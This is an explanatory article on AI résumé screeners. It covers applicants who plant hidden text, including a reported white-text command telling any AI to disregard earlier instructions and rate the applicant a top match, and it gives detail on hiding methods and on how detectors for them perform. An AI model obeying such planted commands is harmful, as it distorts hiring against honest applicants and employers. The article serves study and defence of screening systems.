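# AI Hiring Screeners and Applicants Who Optimize Their Applications

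## How AI screeners read applications and how applicants shape them

Employers often receive more applications than their staff can read, and many use a screener, which is software that scores, ranks or rejects applications before a person reads them or in place of a human reader. Older screeners mostly search for keywords. Newer ones ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to grade how well the applicant fits the job. Applicants know this and write with the software in mind, sometimes by choosing better words and sometimes by lying. Industrial-organizational psychologists, who study people at work and how employers choose them, encountered a similar problem long before AI, because applicants also distort their answers on personality questionnaires. Decades of research on that behavior are relevant to AI screening, though not all of it applies.

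In August 2026, Paul Lee, chief executive of the California captioning company InnoCaption, was reviewing several hundred résumés for a legal and compliance job when he found one with about 1,500 characters of white text on a white background. The text was a command for any AI system handling the file to disregard earlier instructions and class the applicant as a top match, regardless of their real qualifications. Lee compared this to cutting in line and thought it especially bad in someone applying for compliance work. Business Insider published the story on September 6, and the HR news site People Matters and Kim Bo-young (2026), in the Korean paper *Herald Economy*, relayed it.

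### From file to shortlist

Products differ, but *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common sequence, based on work with the recruiting platform hireEZ. Suppose a bookkeeper uploads a two-page PDF for a job in accounts payable.

The application form may stop an applicant before any software opens the résumé. Many employers ask knockout questions, such as whether the applicant holds a required license, and a wrong answer ends the application. In *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), career strategist Julia Toothacre says that recruiters rely on these questions more than on AI and that nobody can trick them. Hidden text can't get an applicant past these questions, but a false answer can until someone checks it.

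If she gets through, the software extracts the text from her file. A PDF stores characters along with their size, color and position on the page, but a typical extractor keeps the characters and drops most of the rest. White text one point high therefore comes out the same as black text in an ordinary size. This makes it possible to hide text that software extracts but a person looking at the page cannot see, even if the system uses no AI.

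Next the screener parses the text into fields such as skills, experience and education. Skills that an applicant hides in white type can end up in the same field as those she lists visibly. Keyword matching or fixed rules then compare the fields with the job's requirements. A bookkeeper who wrote "paid supplier invoices" may lose to one who wrote "accounts payable", though both did the same work. The recruiting consultant Mike Peditto told Dodds that language models are better for applicants here because they don't reject people for using the wrong word.

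Newer screeners also use a language model to grade applications. The program sends the model a prompt containing the employer's instructions and criteria, followed by the applicant's text. The model receives all of it as one stream of words, so a command planted in the résumé may influence the grade. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Applicants normally can't see the criteria, the prompt or the parser, so anyone who plants a command has to guess how the system will handle it.

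The recruiter then gets a list of applicants with scores or ranks, usually with some version of the extracted text. According to Peditto, most tracking systems display all of that text, so recruiters can see anything an applicant typed in white. People Matters reports that Nathalia Aryani, an HR director at the property manager Terra Vista, said hidden prompts may gain an applicant little, because recruiters often work through applications in batches and stop once they have enough good candidates. But if the batches follow the screener's ranking, a low rank can have the same effect as a rejection, even at a company whose software never rejects anyone.

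### How many employers use AI screening

Published estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring range from about a quarter to more than nine in ten, largely because the surveys ask about different things. SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their organizations used AI in HR, and 27% said they used it in recruiting, the most common use. The share that screens applications with AI is probably below 27%, because the recruiting tasks SHRM lists as usual for AI include writing job postings and scheduling interviews as well as screening and matching résumés. Among extra-large organizations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. Large employers also attract more applications, so a given application is probably more likely to be screened by AI than the 27% suggests.

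CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a much higher figure from a 2026 survey by the résumé company Resume Genius, but that figure counts any use of AI in hiring. Only 19% of those hiring managers said AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and 6% said it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review. The two surveys are therefore not far apart on screening itself. The figure above 90%, which Dodds takes from the World Economic Forum, covers any automated system that ranks or filters applications, including a plain keyword search.

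### What applicants do

Applicants' behavior ranges from sensible to fraudulent. The table classifies six kinds by whether the content is true, whether a person can see it, and which step in the sequence it affects.

| Behavior | Is the content true? | Visible on the page? | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | Yes | Yes | Keyword matching, the model's grade |
| Polishing with AI | Usually | Yes | The model's grade, the recruiter's impression |
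| Exaggerating | In part | Yes | Every step, knockout questions included |
| Inventing | No | Yes | Every step, knockout questions included |
| Hidden keywords | Sometimes | No | Parsing, keyword matching, sometimes the grade |
| Hidden instructions | It is a command, so the question hardly applies | No | The model's grade |

Tailoring means rewording or reordering true information to fit a job advertisement. The bookkeeper does it when she changes "paid supplier invoices" to "accounts payable", and Resume Genius's career expert, Eva Chan, recommends this kind of clear match to the posting. Polishing means having a chatbot do the wording, and it is now common. Dodds reports a July 2025 survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse in which 67% of American candidates had used AI in their job search. A chatbot asked to make a line stronger may also make the claim stronger, so the applicant can end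 up exaggerating without quite deciding to.

A bookkeeper who helped with an audit exaggerates if she writes that she ran it. Research on application forms from the early 1990s found that dishonest answers were more common on questions nobody can check, which suggests that this lie is safer than inventing a degree. Some applicants tell riskier lies anyway, and in the same Greenhouse survey 28% of candidates said they had used AI to produce fake work samples. The Markup (2026) published a hiring manager's account of suspect candidates who repeatedly cited non-disclosure agreements when asked about their experience. In one case, a professional contact at an employer listed on the résumé confirmed the job and warmly recommended the man, but the person who then appeared on the video call gave evasive, generic answers.

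Hidden keywords are skills, experience or job requirements listed in hidden text. They are usually words from the job posting in tiny white letters, which Fortune (2024) describes as an old trick that had come back. Zhang and colleagues found the trick in files from 2019, before language models played a large part in screening. About 1% of all résumés in the hireEZ data contained some kind of hidden text.

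Some applicants hide instructions that tell the AI how to judge them, as in the InnoCaption résumé. The head of Zerolook, a flight-search start-up in Zurich, told Business Insider that he had used an AI tool to look for planted prompts in about a fifth of some 350 résumés for two engineering jobs. One résumé contained a command to put that application first, with a plea that the applicant's livelihood depended on it. The applicant had relevant experience, but Zerolook barred him from applying again. According to The Star (2025), Fame Razak, a London technology consultant, added a line calling himself exceptionally well qualified and had five interview invitations within days, though at least one recruiter found the line and rejected him. In *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025), recruiters say that such prompts don't work. Neither account settles whether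 they do, since Razak might have had the five invitations anyway and the recruiters only know about the prompts they noticed.

### Where people disagree about honesty

Hardly anyone objects to tailoring, and I doubt-free defenders of a made-up employer are hard to find.

People disagree about how to judge applicants whose résumés contain hidden text. Natalie Park, a recruiter for the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds such text almost every week and rejects the candidate each time, arguing that applicants should present themselves honestly. Zhang and colleagues label every résumé with deliberately hidden text "malicious". Max Leaming, who runs AI and data science at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, refuses to use that word. He told Dodds that the applicant may not have put the text there, since recruiters and résumé services also gain when a candidate gets through.

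Applicants have a grievance too, since some employers use AI to process applications while forbidding applicants to use it. Sarah Franklin, chief executive of the HR platform Lattice, called hiring a "black box" for the people applying.

Disputes over optimized applications conflate two questions: whether the applicant's claims are true, and whether the screener and the recruiter see the same document. A bookkeeper who knows Excel and hides the word forty times in white type has claimed nothing false, so the only objection is to the concealment. A colleague who falsely claims in plain black type to have run an audit has lied without hiding anything. An employer who treats the first as worse than the second should recognize that it is punishing the method, which it may have reasons to do.

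Omissions are even harder to judge. *Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters* (Sandle, 2026) reports survey data suggesting that candidates use AI to remove signs of age and seniority because they fear human judgment as much as software. A candidate who drops a graduation year withholds something a fair employer would ignore anyway, but one who drops ten years of management experience may withhold something important to the job. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) advises applicants to optimize for being understood and not to try to outwit the machine. This is sensible advice, but it is a poor rule for auditors because they have only the file and must guess at the applicant's purpose.

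### Response distortion

Psychologists use a narrower concept called response distortion, or faking, which means deliberately misdescribing oneself on an assessment to look better. It includes exaggerating and inventing but not tailoring. Most of the research concerns personality questionnaires. Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, thought it would be surprising if most applicants did not fake some answers. Applicants want the job, the better answer to an item like "I am a productive person" is obvious, and employers cannot look up whether it is true. William Whyte's 1956 bestseller *The Organization Man* had an appendix on how to cheat on such tests.

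Rosse and colleagues distinguish faking from self-deception. Someone who sincerely believes she is more organized than she is has an inflated opinion of herself, but she isn't faking. The distinction matters in practice because this kind of self-deception is associated with high self-esteem and low levels of depression. An employer who adjusted scores to remove it would remove part of the personality the test is meant to measure.

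People can clearly fake their answers on tests. Researchers have tested this by asking one group to answer honestly and another to look as good as possible, and a 1995 meta-analysis, which pooled many such studies, found that faking raised scores by nearly half a standard deviation. In the 1990s, researchers still disagreed about whether real applicants fake, and the manual for one commercial test had put the rate at practically nil. Rosse and colleagues compared 197 applicants to a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort, mostly for seasonal jobs such as housekeeper and front desk clerk, with 73 people already in those jobs, who knew that their managers would not see the answers. The applicants distorted their answers significantly more. Psychologists use the term "score inflation" for the rise in average scores when people answer to get a job rather than for research.

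Résumé claims like "strong communicator" resemble questionnaire answers, but an employer can check a degree or a date. Hidden instructions are the main difference from what the older research studied. A person filling in a questionnaire can only choose among the answers offered, whereas a hidden instruction is meant to change how the application is scored.

### The measures

Effect size, written d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If applicants average 55 on a conscientiousness scale, people already in the job average 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves an average person above about 69% of the group.

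Criterion validity is the correlation between an assessment score and later job performance. At 0, the score is useless for predicting performance, and at 1 it predicts perfectly. At 0.2, people who score one standard deviation above average perform, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation above average. A screener with a validity of 0 still produces a ranked list, so the list is not evidence that the screener works. In the SHRM survey, 56% of HR professionals said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments, and probably few of them know their own screener's validity.

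The selection ratio is the share of applicants who are hired or go on to the next stage. The same amount of faking does far more harm when this ratio is low. If five of 100 applicants exaggerate enough to reach the top of the ranking, they take a tenth of the places when the employer interviews 50 and all of the places when it interviews five.

Detectors of hidden text or faking need other measures. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector catches, precision is the share of its flags that are right, and the base rate is how common real cases are. If a detector catches 90% of manipulated résumés and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, its precision depends heavily on the base rate. Among 10,000 résumés with a base rate of 1%, it catches 90 of the 100 manipulated résumés and also flags 495 honest ones, so its precision is about 15%. With a base rate of 20%, the same detector catches 1,800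 manipulated résumés and flags 400 honest ones, so its precision is about 82%.

Detectors can produce many false flags, in which they mark an honest applicant as a manipulator. Zhang and colleagues ran DataSentinel, a general-purpose detector of prompt injection, on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. It caught 87 of those 100, a recall of 87%, but it also flagged more than 9,000 honest applicants, so its precision was 0.9%.

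## Measuring whether distortion changes who gets hired

Psychologists who study whether faking harms employers ask whether it lowers criterion validity, so that scores predict job performance less well, and whether it changes who gets hired. They worked on validity for decades and paid much less attention to hiring decisions, even though a test can keep most of its validity while people who faked fill the top of the ranking. Someone who audits an AI screener can overlook this too, because accuracy figures for screeners are also averages over everyone who applied.

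### How much real applicants inflate their scores

Applicants outscore current employees on personality tests, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Testing the same people twice avoids this problem. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled 20 studies in which people took a personality test once as real applicants and once when little depended on the result. They scored moderately higher as applicants, and their scores were slightly less spread out. According to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?*, the increase was 0.44 standard deviations for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness.

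Inflation was larger in studies that tested people as applicants first than in studies that tested them as applicants second, so an employer that runs this comparison on its own staff should expect the order to affect the result.

Participants told to fake in laboratory studies inflate their scores on most personality traits more than real applicants do. Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021), in *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, cite a meta-analysis in which such participants raised their conscientiousness scores by 0.89 standard deviations and their emotional stability scores by 0.93. Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, followed 448 applicants for teacher training in Austria who answered the same questions in a voluntary survey and again in the admission exam. Their emotional stability scores rose by more than 0.9, but conscientiousness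 rose by only 0.30 and agreeableness by 0.19. The applicants had already rated their conscientiousness at 4.3 out of 5 in the survey, so they had little room to raise it.

Inflation changes a ranking only when some applicants inflate their scores more than others. If every applicant gains half a standard deviation, an employer hiring the top ten hires the same ten. In that case, however, an employer with a fixed pass mark based on the scores of current staff would let too many people through.

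### Does faking lower validity?

Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, called the worry about distortion a red herring. They pooled research on lie scales, which are sets of questionnaire items for spotting people who describe themselves too favorably. A typical item is "I have never lied in my life", which hardly anyone can truthfully endorse. Scores on these scales had almost no correlation with job performance (0.01) or counterproductive behavior (−0.03), and a modest correlation with performance in training (0.19).

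Ones and colleagues also found that using lie scales to correct personality scores made no practical difference to how well the scores predicted performance. The correction removes the part of a conscientiousness score that rises and falls with the lie-scale score, which should improve prediction if faking adds noise. Lie-scale scores also correlated with real differences in conscientiousness and emotional stability, so an applicant who claims never to be late may be lying or may be unusually punctual.

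These results are strong evidence that lie scales do little to predict performance. They are weaker evidence that faking is harmless, because a lie scale that measured faking badly would give the same results. Rosse and colleagues objected that most of the scales in this literature mix deliberate faking with sincere self-deception, and noted that Ones and colleagues had not compared types of jobs. Being good at giving pleasing answers might help a clerk who deals with each customer once, but it would be a bad trait in a bank examiner.

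Later researchers compared validity directly, and most found a drop. In *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings*, Loy, Christiansen and colleagues put average validity at 0.17 when little depended on the test and 0.13 when people took it to get a job. Those figures come from different studies of different tests and jobs. In matched studies, which compare like with like, validity was 0.27 with little at stake and 0.12 with a job at stake. An employer who hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants would get people who perform about 0.47 standard deviations above the average applicant if validity is 0.27, but only about 0.21 above if it is 0.12.

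Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, found a smaller loss in 80 paired samples of honest and motivated respondents. Validity fell by 0.05 to 0.08 depending on the trait, and the tests kept 64% to 72% of the validity they had with honest respondents. In 55 of the 80 samples, the motivated respondents had been told to fake, and such people fake more than real applicants do, but validity also fell in the 25 samples of real applicants.

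Some studies find no clear loss of validity among applicants. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) reports that at two large financial institutions, with 2,942 and 2,880 people, the same test predicted the same performance measure about equally well for applicants and existing staff, although the applicants showed signs of managing their image. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, found correlations of 0.18 for employees and 0.14 for applicants, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they had only ten samples of applicants, against 92 of employees, which is probably too few to tell whether a gap of 0.04 is real. Only about 12% of the studies they reviewed tested real applicants and measured their performance later, as an employer would.

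*Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025), a critical review of the field, concludes that faking reduces the tests' validity but that they keep meaningful predictive value. That seems a fair reading of the numbers. Ones and colleagues were right that personality tests remain useful despite faking, but they probably underestimated how much validity is lost.

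### Could faking be a good sign?

Some psychologists think employers should welcome some faking. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) quotes one who asks how someone who can't fake a questionnaire item could work at Disney, smiling all day at children who stamp on their feet. On this view, an applicant who works out what the employer wants and answers accordingly shows a social skill that will be useful on the job, and the test may predict performance partly because people fake.

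Tett and Simonet disagree. Their example is an employer who tests wedding planners for conscientiousness because the job involves keeping track of many details. If high scores partly reflect ambition or a talent for guessing the right answer, they may still correlate with performance, but the employer is no longer choosing people for conscientiousness. Tett and Simonet argue that a good correlation cannot make up for the loss of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

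In an experiment with 652 online workers, Huber and colleagues found signs that faking on ordinary rating scales propped up their correlations with performance while making the scales worse measures of the traits. Some workers answered once honestly and once under instructions to fake, and the rest had a small incentive to fake. Most of the performance measures were self-reports, so a habit of self-flattery could have raised both the trait scores and the performance scores, inflating the correlation. An employer who sees a good correlation should therefore check where its performance data come from.

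### What happened to the ranking at the ski resort

Rosse and colleagues studied the hiring decision itself. Their 197 applicants and 73 employees at the Colorado ski-resort firm answered a personality questionnaire with the items of a lie scale scattered through it. They chose a scale that detects deliberate faking and mostly excludes self-deception. Applicants averaged 11.4 on it and employees 7.5, a gap of 1.09 standard deviations, and 18% of the applicants scored higher than any employee. The applicants' average was close to the 12.3 that the scale's developer had recorded for people told to play up their good points.

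Applicants varied widely in how much they faked. Rosse and colleagues called distortion extreme if a score was at least three standard deviations above the employees' average, and 13% of applicants met that threshold. They then ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness and counted how many extreme distorters an employer would hire by working down from the top. If distortion were unrelated to the ranking, about one of the top eight would be an extreme distorter.

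A second ranking used each person's conscientiousness score minus their distortion score. The table gives the number of extreme distorters among the hires under each ranking.

| Share of applicants hired | People hired | Extreme distorters, original ranking | Extreme distorters, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 10% | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 20% | 32 | 14 | 8 |
| 30% | 49 | 16 | 11 |
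| 50% | 81 | 19 | 17 |
| Everyone | 162 | 21 | 21 |

Seven of the top eight applicants were extreme distorters. Subtraction reduced this to four, still half of the hires. At a selection ratio of 10%, it removed one person out of nine, which Rosse and colleagues attributed to chance in a small sample. It had a larger effect at 20% and 30%, but almost none by 50%.

The subtraction also changed the ranks of people who had not faked. The applicant ranked first in the new ranking had been 14th in the old one and had a distortion score well below average. Rosse and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of applicant pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Here it was 0.50, so roughly one pair in four was in opposite orders.

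This study shows that an employer's choice of hires can depend heavily on how much people fake. It doesn't show that the second list was better, because Rosse and colleagues had no data on how anyone later performed. Subtracting a distortion score automatically lowers the ranking of people with high distortion scores, so some of them were bound to drop off the list. If lie scales also pick up some real conscientiousness, as Ones and colleagues found, then the subtraction penalized a few applicants who had truthfully described themselves as dutiful. Later research on correcting scores has also been mostly discouraging.

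Other studies from the 1990s fit the pattern in the table. Rosse and colleagues cite one in which correcting scores on a different questionnaire left validity unchanged but changed who was hired, especially when the employer took fewer than half of the applicants. Another found that faking on a biographical form had little effect on who was hired, but its selection ratio was 50%, where an effect would be hard to see.

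Rosse and colleagues suspected that the problem is worse for other jobs. The applicants they studied were seeking seasonal resort work and probably had little experience with personality tests. Managers and executives have more practice with these tests and more room to embellish.

### Why validity can hold steady while the top of the list changes

A correlation covers all applicants, but hiring depends on the few ranked highest. A hypothetical example shows how poorly a correlation can reflect who gets hired.

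Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 jobs, and the test has a validity of 0.20 when everyone answers honestly. Now suppose 20 applicants, who are neither better nor worse at the job than the rest, fake their answers and each raise their score by three standard deviations. The fakers take about 14 of the 20 jobs, but validity across all 1,000 applicants falls only from 0.20 to about 0.18, because the other 980 scores haven't changed. In a sample of this size, nobody could tell that drop from chance. Three standard deviations is a large boost, and a smaller one gives a milder version of the same result.

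Faking lowers the quality of the hires far more than it lowers the correlation. If all applicants answered honestly, the 20 people hired would perform on average about 0.48 standard deviations above the average applicant. When some fake their answers, the figure is about 0.24, so the employer loses half the benefit of testing. If it had 500 jobs to fill, it would lose only about 2% of that benefit.

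Researchers have trouble seeing this effect in real data because they can measure job performance only for people who were hired. Those people's scores all lie in a narrow band near the top, which weakens any correlation between scores and performance. Personality tests have low validity to begin with, so even a small drop can make the remaining correlation hard to distinguish from noise. Rosse and colleagues argue that validity among the top scorers may be close to zero even where validity across all applicants looks normal. Published studies are little help in checking this, since only three of those that Watrin and colleagues analyzed reported a selection ratio.

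### Running the comparison on an AI screener

Applicants who take a psychologist's test twice remember the first attempt, but an AI screener can grade two versions of the same application independently. An auditor can therefore compare the ranking the screener produced with the ranking it would have produced without the suspected distortion.

The comparison should use the employer's actual selection ratio, which may differ from the one in the software's settings. If the software passes 200 of 1,000 applications but the recruiter reads only 30, the relevant ratio is 3% rather than 20%.

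The way to make an undistorted version of an application depends on how the applicant distorted it. For hidden text, the auditor simply deletes everything a person looking at the page cannot see. For AI polishing, the auditor can have the same facts written up in different words. Exaggeration is harder to undo, as it was with questionnaires, because the file doesn't contain the truth. The auditor can check a sample of claims and correct them, or write test résumés whose facts are known from the start.

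Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés in which one was known to be better, then counted how often a screener picked it. Starting from 186 real job advertisements, they had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications, then made weaker versions by removing some requirements and stronger ones by adding preferred skills. They call the share of correct picks "criterion validity", though psychologists use that term for how well a test predicts an outcome such as job performance, which the study did not measure. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, scored 0.96, and larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones may do better still. Most models had more trouble when the two résumés were similar, as those of applicants just above and below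 a cutoff usually are.

The auditor should grade each version separately. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) scores every résumé on its own against a rubric for the occupation and compares the scores afterward. If a decision then changes when only the presentation has changed, the cause can't be another résumé in the prompt. Models can be sensitive to the order of résumés. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), two of the models chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. A language model may also grade the same file differently on different days, so it is worth grading the unchanged applications twice and counting how many places go to different applicants. Only changes beyond that number can count as an effect of the distortion.

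The next step is to count the applicants who make the shortlist in one ranking but not the other, and to identify them. Changes in scores are a poor substitute for this count. *Can AI Judge You?* reports cases where models changed a résumé's score without changing the recommendation to shortlist it, and it found that the same score had different meanings across models. A hidden keyword that adds five points may move an applicant near the cutoff onto the shortlist but may make no difference to one in the middle of the list.

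Summary measures of the whole ranking can be just as misleading. Take 1,000 applicants and 20 places again, and imagine that 20 ordinary applicants hide instructions that lift them to the top. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs, and fewer than 4% of them include one of the 20, so a screener's accuracy at picking the better of two applicants can't fall by more than four percentage points. Kendall's tau between the clean and the manipulated rankings would be about 0.96, which most people would read as near-perfect agreement, even though the manipulators would have taken all 20 places. Tests that plant text in résumés to see how far real models move those résumés therefore need to report results at the cutoff.

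A change in who makes the shortlist is not always harmful. If hidden instructions put someone on it, the ranking without them is more trustworthy, because the instructions contain no information about the applicant. But when the bookkeeper tailors her application by changing "paid supplier invoices" to "accounts payable" and moves from 60th place to 15th, the screener may have ranked her too low the first time. To find out, the auditor has to ask someone who knows the job to read both versions without seeing the scores.

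## Finding hidden text in résumé files

The Star reports that Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found a line addressed to ChatGPT at the bottom of a résumé for an engineering job by turning all the text in the file black before reading it. Anyone can do this with a single file, but an employer with thousands of files needs software that compares the text a person sees on the page with the text a program extracts.

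Zhang and colleagues ran the first large test of such software, on 196,682 résumés from hireEZ with names and contact details removed. Of these, 83,277 came from hireEZ's product for matching applicants to jobs and cover July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several providers' applicant tracking systems and go back to July 2019, so they also cover the period before ChatGPT. hireEZ has a stake in the results because it took part in the research and now runs both detectors in its product.

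### How the two detectors work

Zhang and colleagues' first detector, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, checks every piece of text in the PDF against four simple rules and marks it as suspicious if a person probably can't see it. It uses a language model only if one of the rules flags something.

One rule flags text smaller than about 4 points, since ordinary résumé text is 10 or 12. Another flags text whose color is less than 15 units from the color behind it. A computer stores a color as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and the distance between two colors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Black text is about 442 units from a white page. Very light gray text, with all three numbers at 250, is only about 9 units away, so the rule flags it.

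The remaining rules use an image of the page. The software renders the area where the text should be and measures how much the pixels vary in brightness. If the standard deviation is below 3, the area looks blank, even if the file contains text there. The software also flags the text if less than 1.5% of the pixels in the area differ from the background. This catches text that is in the file but that a PDF viewer never draws.

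The rules marked something in about 2% of résumés. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then reads the marked excerpts and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate the screener or an accident. One excerpt classified as manipulation is enough to flag the file. GPT-5 cleared roughly half of the files it read.

The rules check whether a person can see the text, and the language model is used to estimate why it is there. Suppose the bookkeeper made her PDF with a free converter that left a pale watermark. The rules would correctly flag the watermark, and the model would then have to classify it as unintentional. An employer who only wants to keep hidden text from affecting the ranking can delete all invisible text without judging intent, which matters only if the employer plans to penalize applicants for hiding text.

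The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, turns each page into an image and separately extracts all the text from the file. GPT-5 then compares the two, lists whatever appears in the extracted text but not on the page, and classifies each difference as deliberate or accidental. Because this method doesn't rely on rules about type or color, it can catch ways of hiding text that nobody has written a rule for. But the model has to match a long text against many images, so it sometimes overlooks hidden text in long documents and sometimes reports that visible text is missing.

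*CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden prompts in PDFs, describes an earlier detector, PhantomLint, that also looks for differences between the displayed and extracted versions of PDFs and web pages.

### How often the detectors were right

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the more recent set of résumés and compared the results for the 62,029 files both could process. A quarter of the files dropped out, mainly because the page comparison timed out on unusually long résumés. Reviewers then checked a sample of each group by hand. They counted a case as confirmed if the text was really in the file, a person could not easily see it, and it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence a screener.

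| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Only the rule-based detector | 276 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Only the page comparison | 85 | 85 | 41 | 48% |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

When the two detectors agree, they are almost certainly right about the hidden text, but when only one flags a file, it is right slightly more than half the time. The rule-based detector's mistakes were mostly flags on design elements, such as decorative text in the background color, watermark fragments and oddly formatted headers. The page comparison's mistakes were mostly hallucinations, in which the model labeled visible text as hidden.

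Applying these shares to the full groups gives each detector's precision. The rule-based detector flagged 793 files, of which about 683 were real cases, for a precision of 86.1%. The page comparison flagged 602, of which 558 were real, for a precision of 92.7%, but it missed more cases. The two detectors together found about 724 real cases, of which the page comparison found only 77% and the rules found 94%.

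The rules were also much faster and cheaper. They took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the page comparison took almost 25 seconds and cost 1.34 cents. For about 200,000 résumés, that comes to 75 hours of computing and $20 for the rules, against 1,380 hours and $2,680 for the page comparison. Even the page comparison costs little next to a recruiter's time, but it found few additional cases. Running it on all 62,029 files cost about $830 and added 41 confirmed cases that the rules had missed, or about $20 for each. It also added 44 false flags that someone would have to review.

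"Confirmed" has a limited meaning here because the reviewers judged intent from the text alone and nobody asked the applicants. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, says that the team does not attribute malicious intent to the applicants and that some may have used templates that already contained hidden text (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University). This is more cautious than the paper's label, "malicious". An employer who rejects applicants because of a flag will make some mistakes that are counted as successes in the table.

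### How many cases did both detectors miss?

Zhang and colleagues say that missed cases appear to be rare, because they found no hidden text in 100 files that neither detector had flagged, but they acknowledge that they can't claim there were no missed cases. If 3% of the unflagged files contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, then, the sample rules out only rates above about 3%, and 3% of 61,151 is about 1,800 files. At that rate, the detectors would have missed two and a half times as many résumés as they found, and about 4% of all the résumés would have had hidden text.

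The overlap between the detectors suggests a much smaller number. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The page comparison found 558 real cases, and the rules had also caught 517 of them, or 93%. If the rules catch 93% of all real cases, there were about 737 in total, and both detectors missed about 13 of them.

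This calculation assumes that the page comparison works as well on cases the rules miss as it does on other cases, which is probably too optimistic. Both detectors start from text that software extracts from the PDF, and both use GPT-5 to judge what is deliberate, so they are likely to miss some of the same cases. *CrackedPDFs* describes fonts that display one character while the file contains another, and no rule about size, color or ink would catch that. Some applicants hide things outside the text. According to The Star, one put more than 120 lines of code into the file data of a headshot photo.

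The true number of missed cases is probably much closer to 13 than to 1,800, but nobody has measured it. Reading more unflagged files would have narrowed the range with little effort. If the reviewers had read about 250 and found no hidden text, they could have said with the same confidence that the detectors missed fewer cases than they caught. With 3,000 clean files, the upper limit would fall to about 60 missed cases. An auditor should budget for this work, because a vendor's precision figure doesn't measure missed cases.

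### Why ordinary prompt-injection detectors fail on résumés

General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did poorly when Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on the same 10,000 résumés. DataSentinel flagged nearly everyone, while the other two missed most of the hidden text. PromptArmor, which asks a reasoning model whether a text has been tampered with, caught 7 of the 100 résumés with hidden text. PromptGuard, a classifier Meta trained on a large collection of known attacks, caught 5. Each also flagged five or six honest applicants, so nearly half of PromptArmor's flags and more than half of PromptGuard's were wrong.

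PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for commands, but most people who hide text in a résumé hide lists such as "Build Tools: Ant, Maven, Gradle". Those words aren't suspicious in themselves, so software that receives only the text can't tell that they were hidden. In the more recent hireEZ data, hidden instructions made up 9.5% of the cases. If the test files had a similar mix, a detector that found every command and nothing else would have caught nine or ten of the 100. PromptArmor's 7% may therefore be a decent result for a tool made to find commands, though an employer who relied on it would miss more than nine cases in ten.

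DataSentinel's false flags are harder to explain. Its developers trained it to be especially sensitive to planted instructions, and a résumé is an unusual kind of document. Either might contribute, but Zhang and colleagues do not identify a specific cause. They attribute the weak results of all three detectors partly to length, because a short planted line is easily lost among a résumé's many lines of ordinary text.

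The test can't rank the hireEZ detectors against the others, because its 100 positive files were chosen from those that both hireEZ detectors had already flagged, so both were guaranteed to catch them all. That selection doesn't explain the poor results of PromptArmor and PromptGuard, which missed almost all of the files even though these were the clearest cases available.

### What applicants hide, and how often

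The rule-based detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the recent set and 0.91% in the longer one. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because they may have missed cases, but the count also includes false flags. If 14% of all the flags were wrong, as in the sample that people checked, about 1,750 were correct, or 0.9% of all résumés, so "about 1%" is still a fair estimate.

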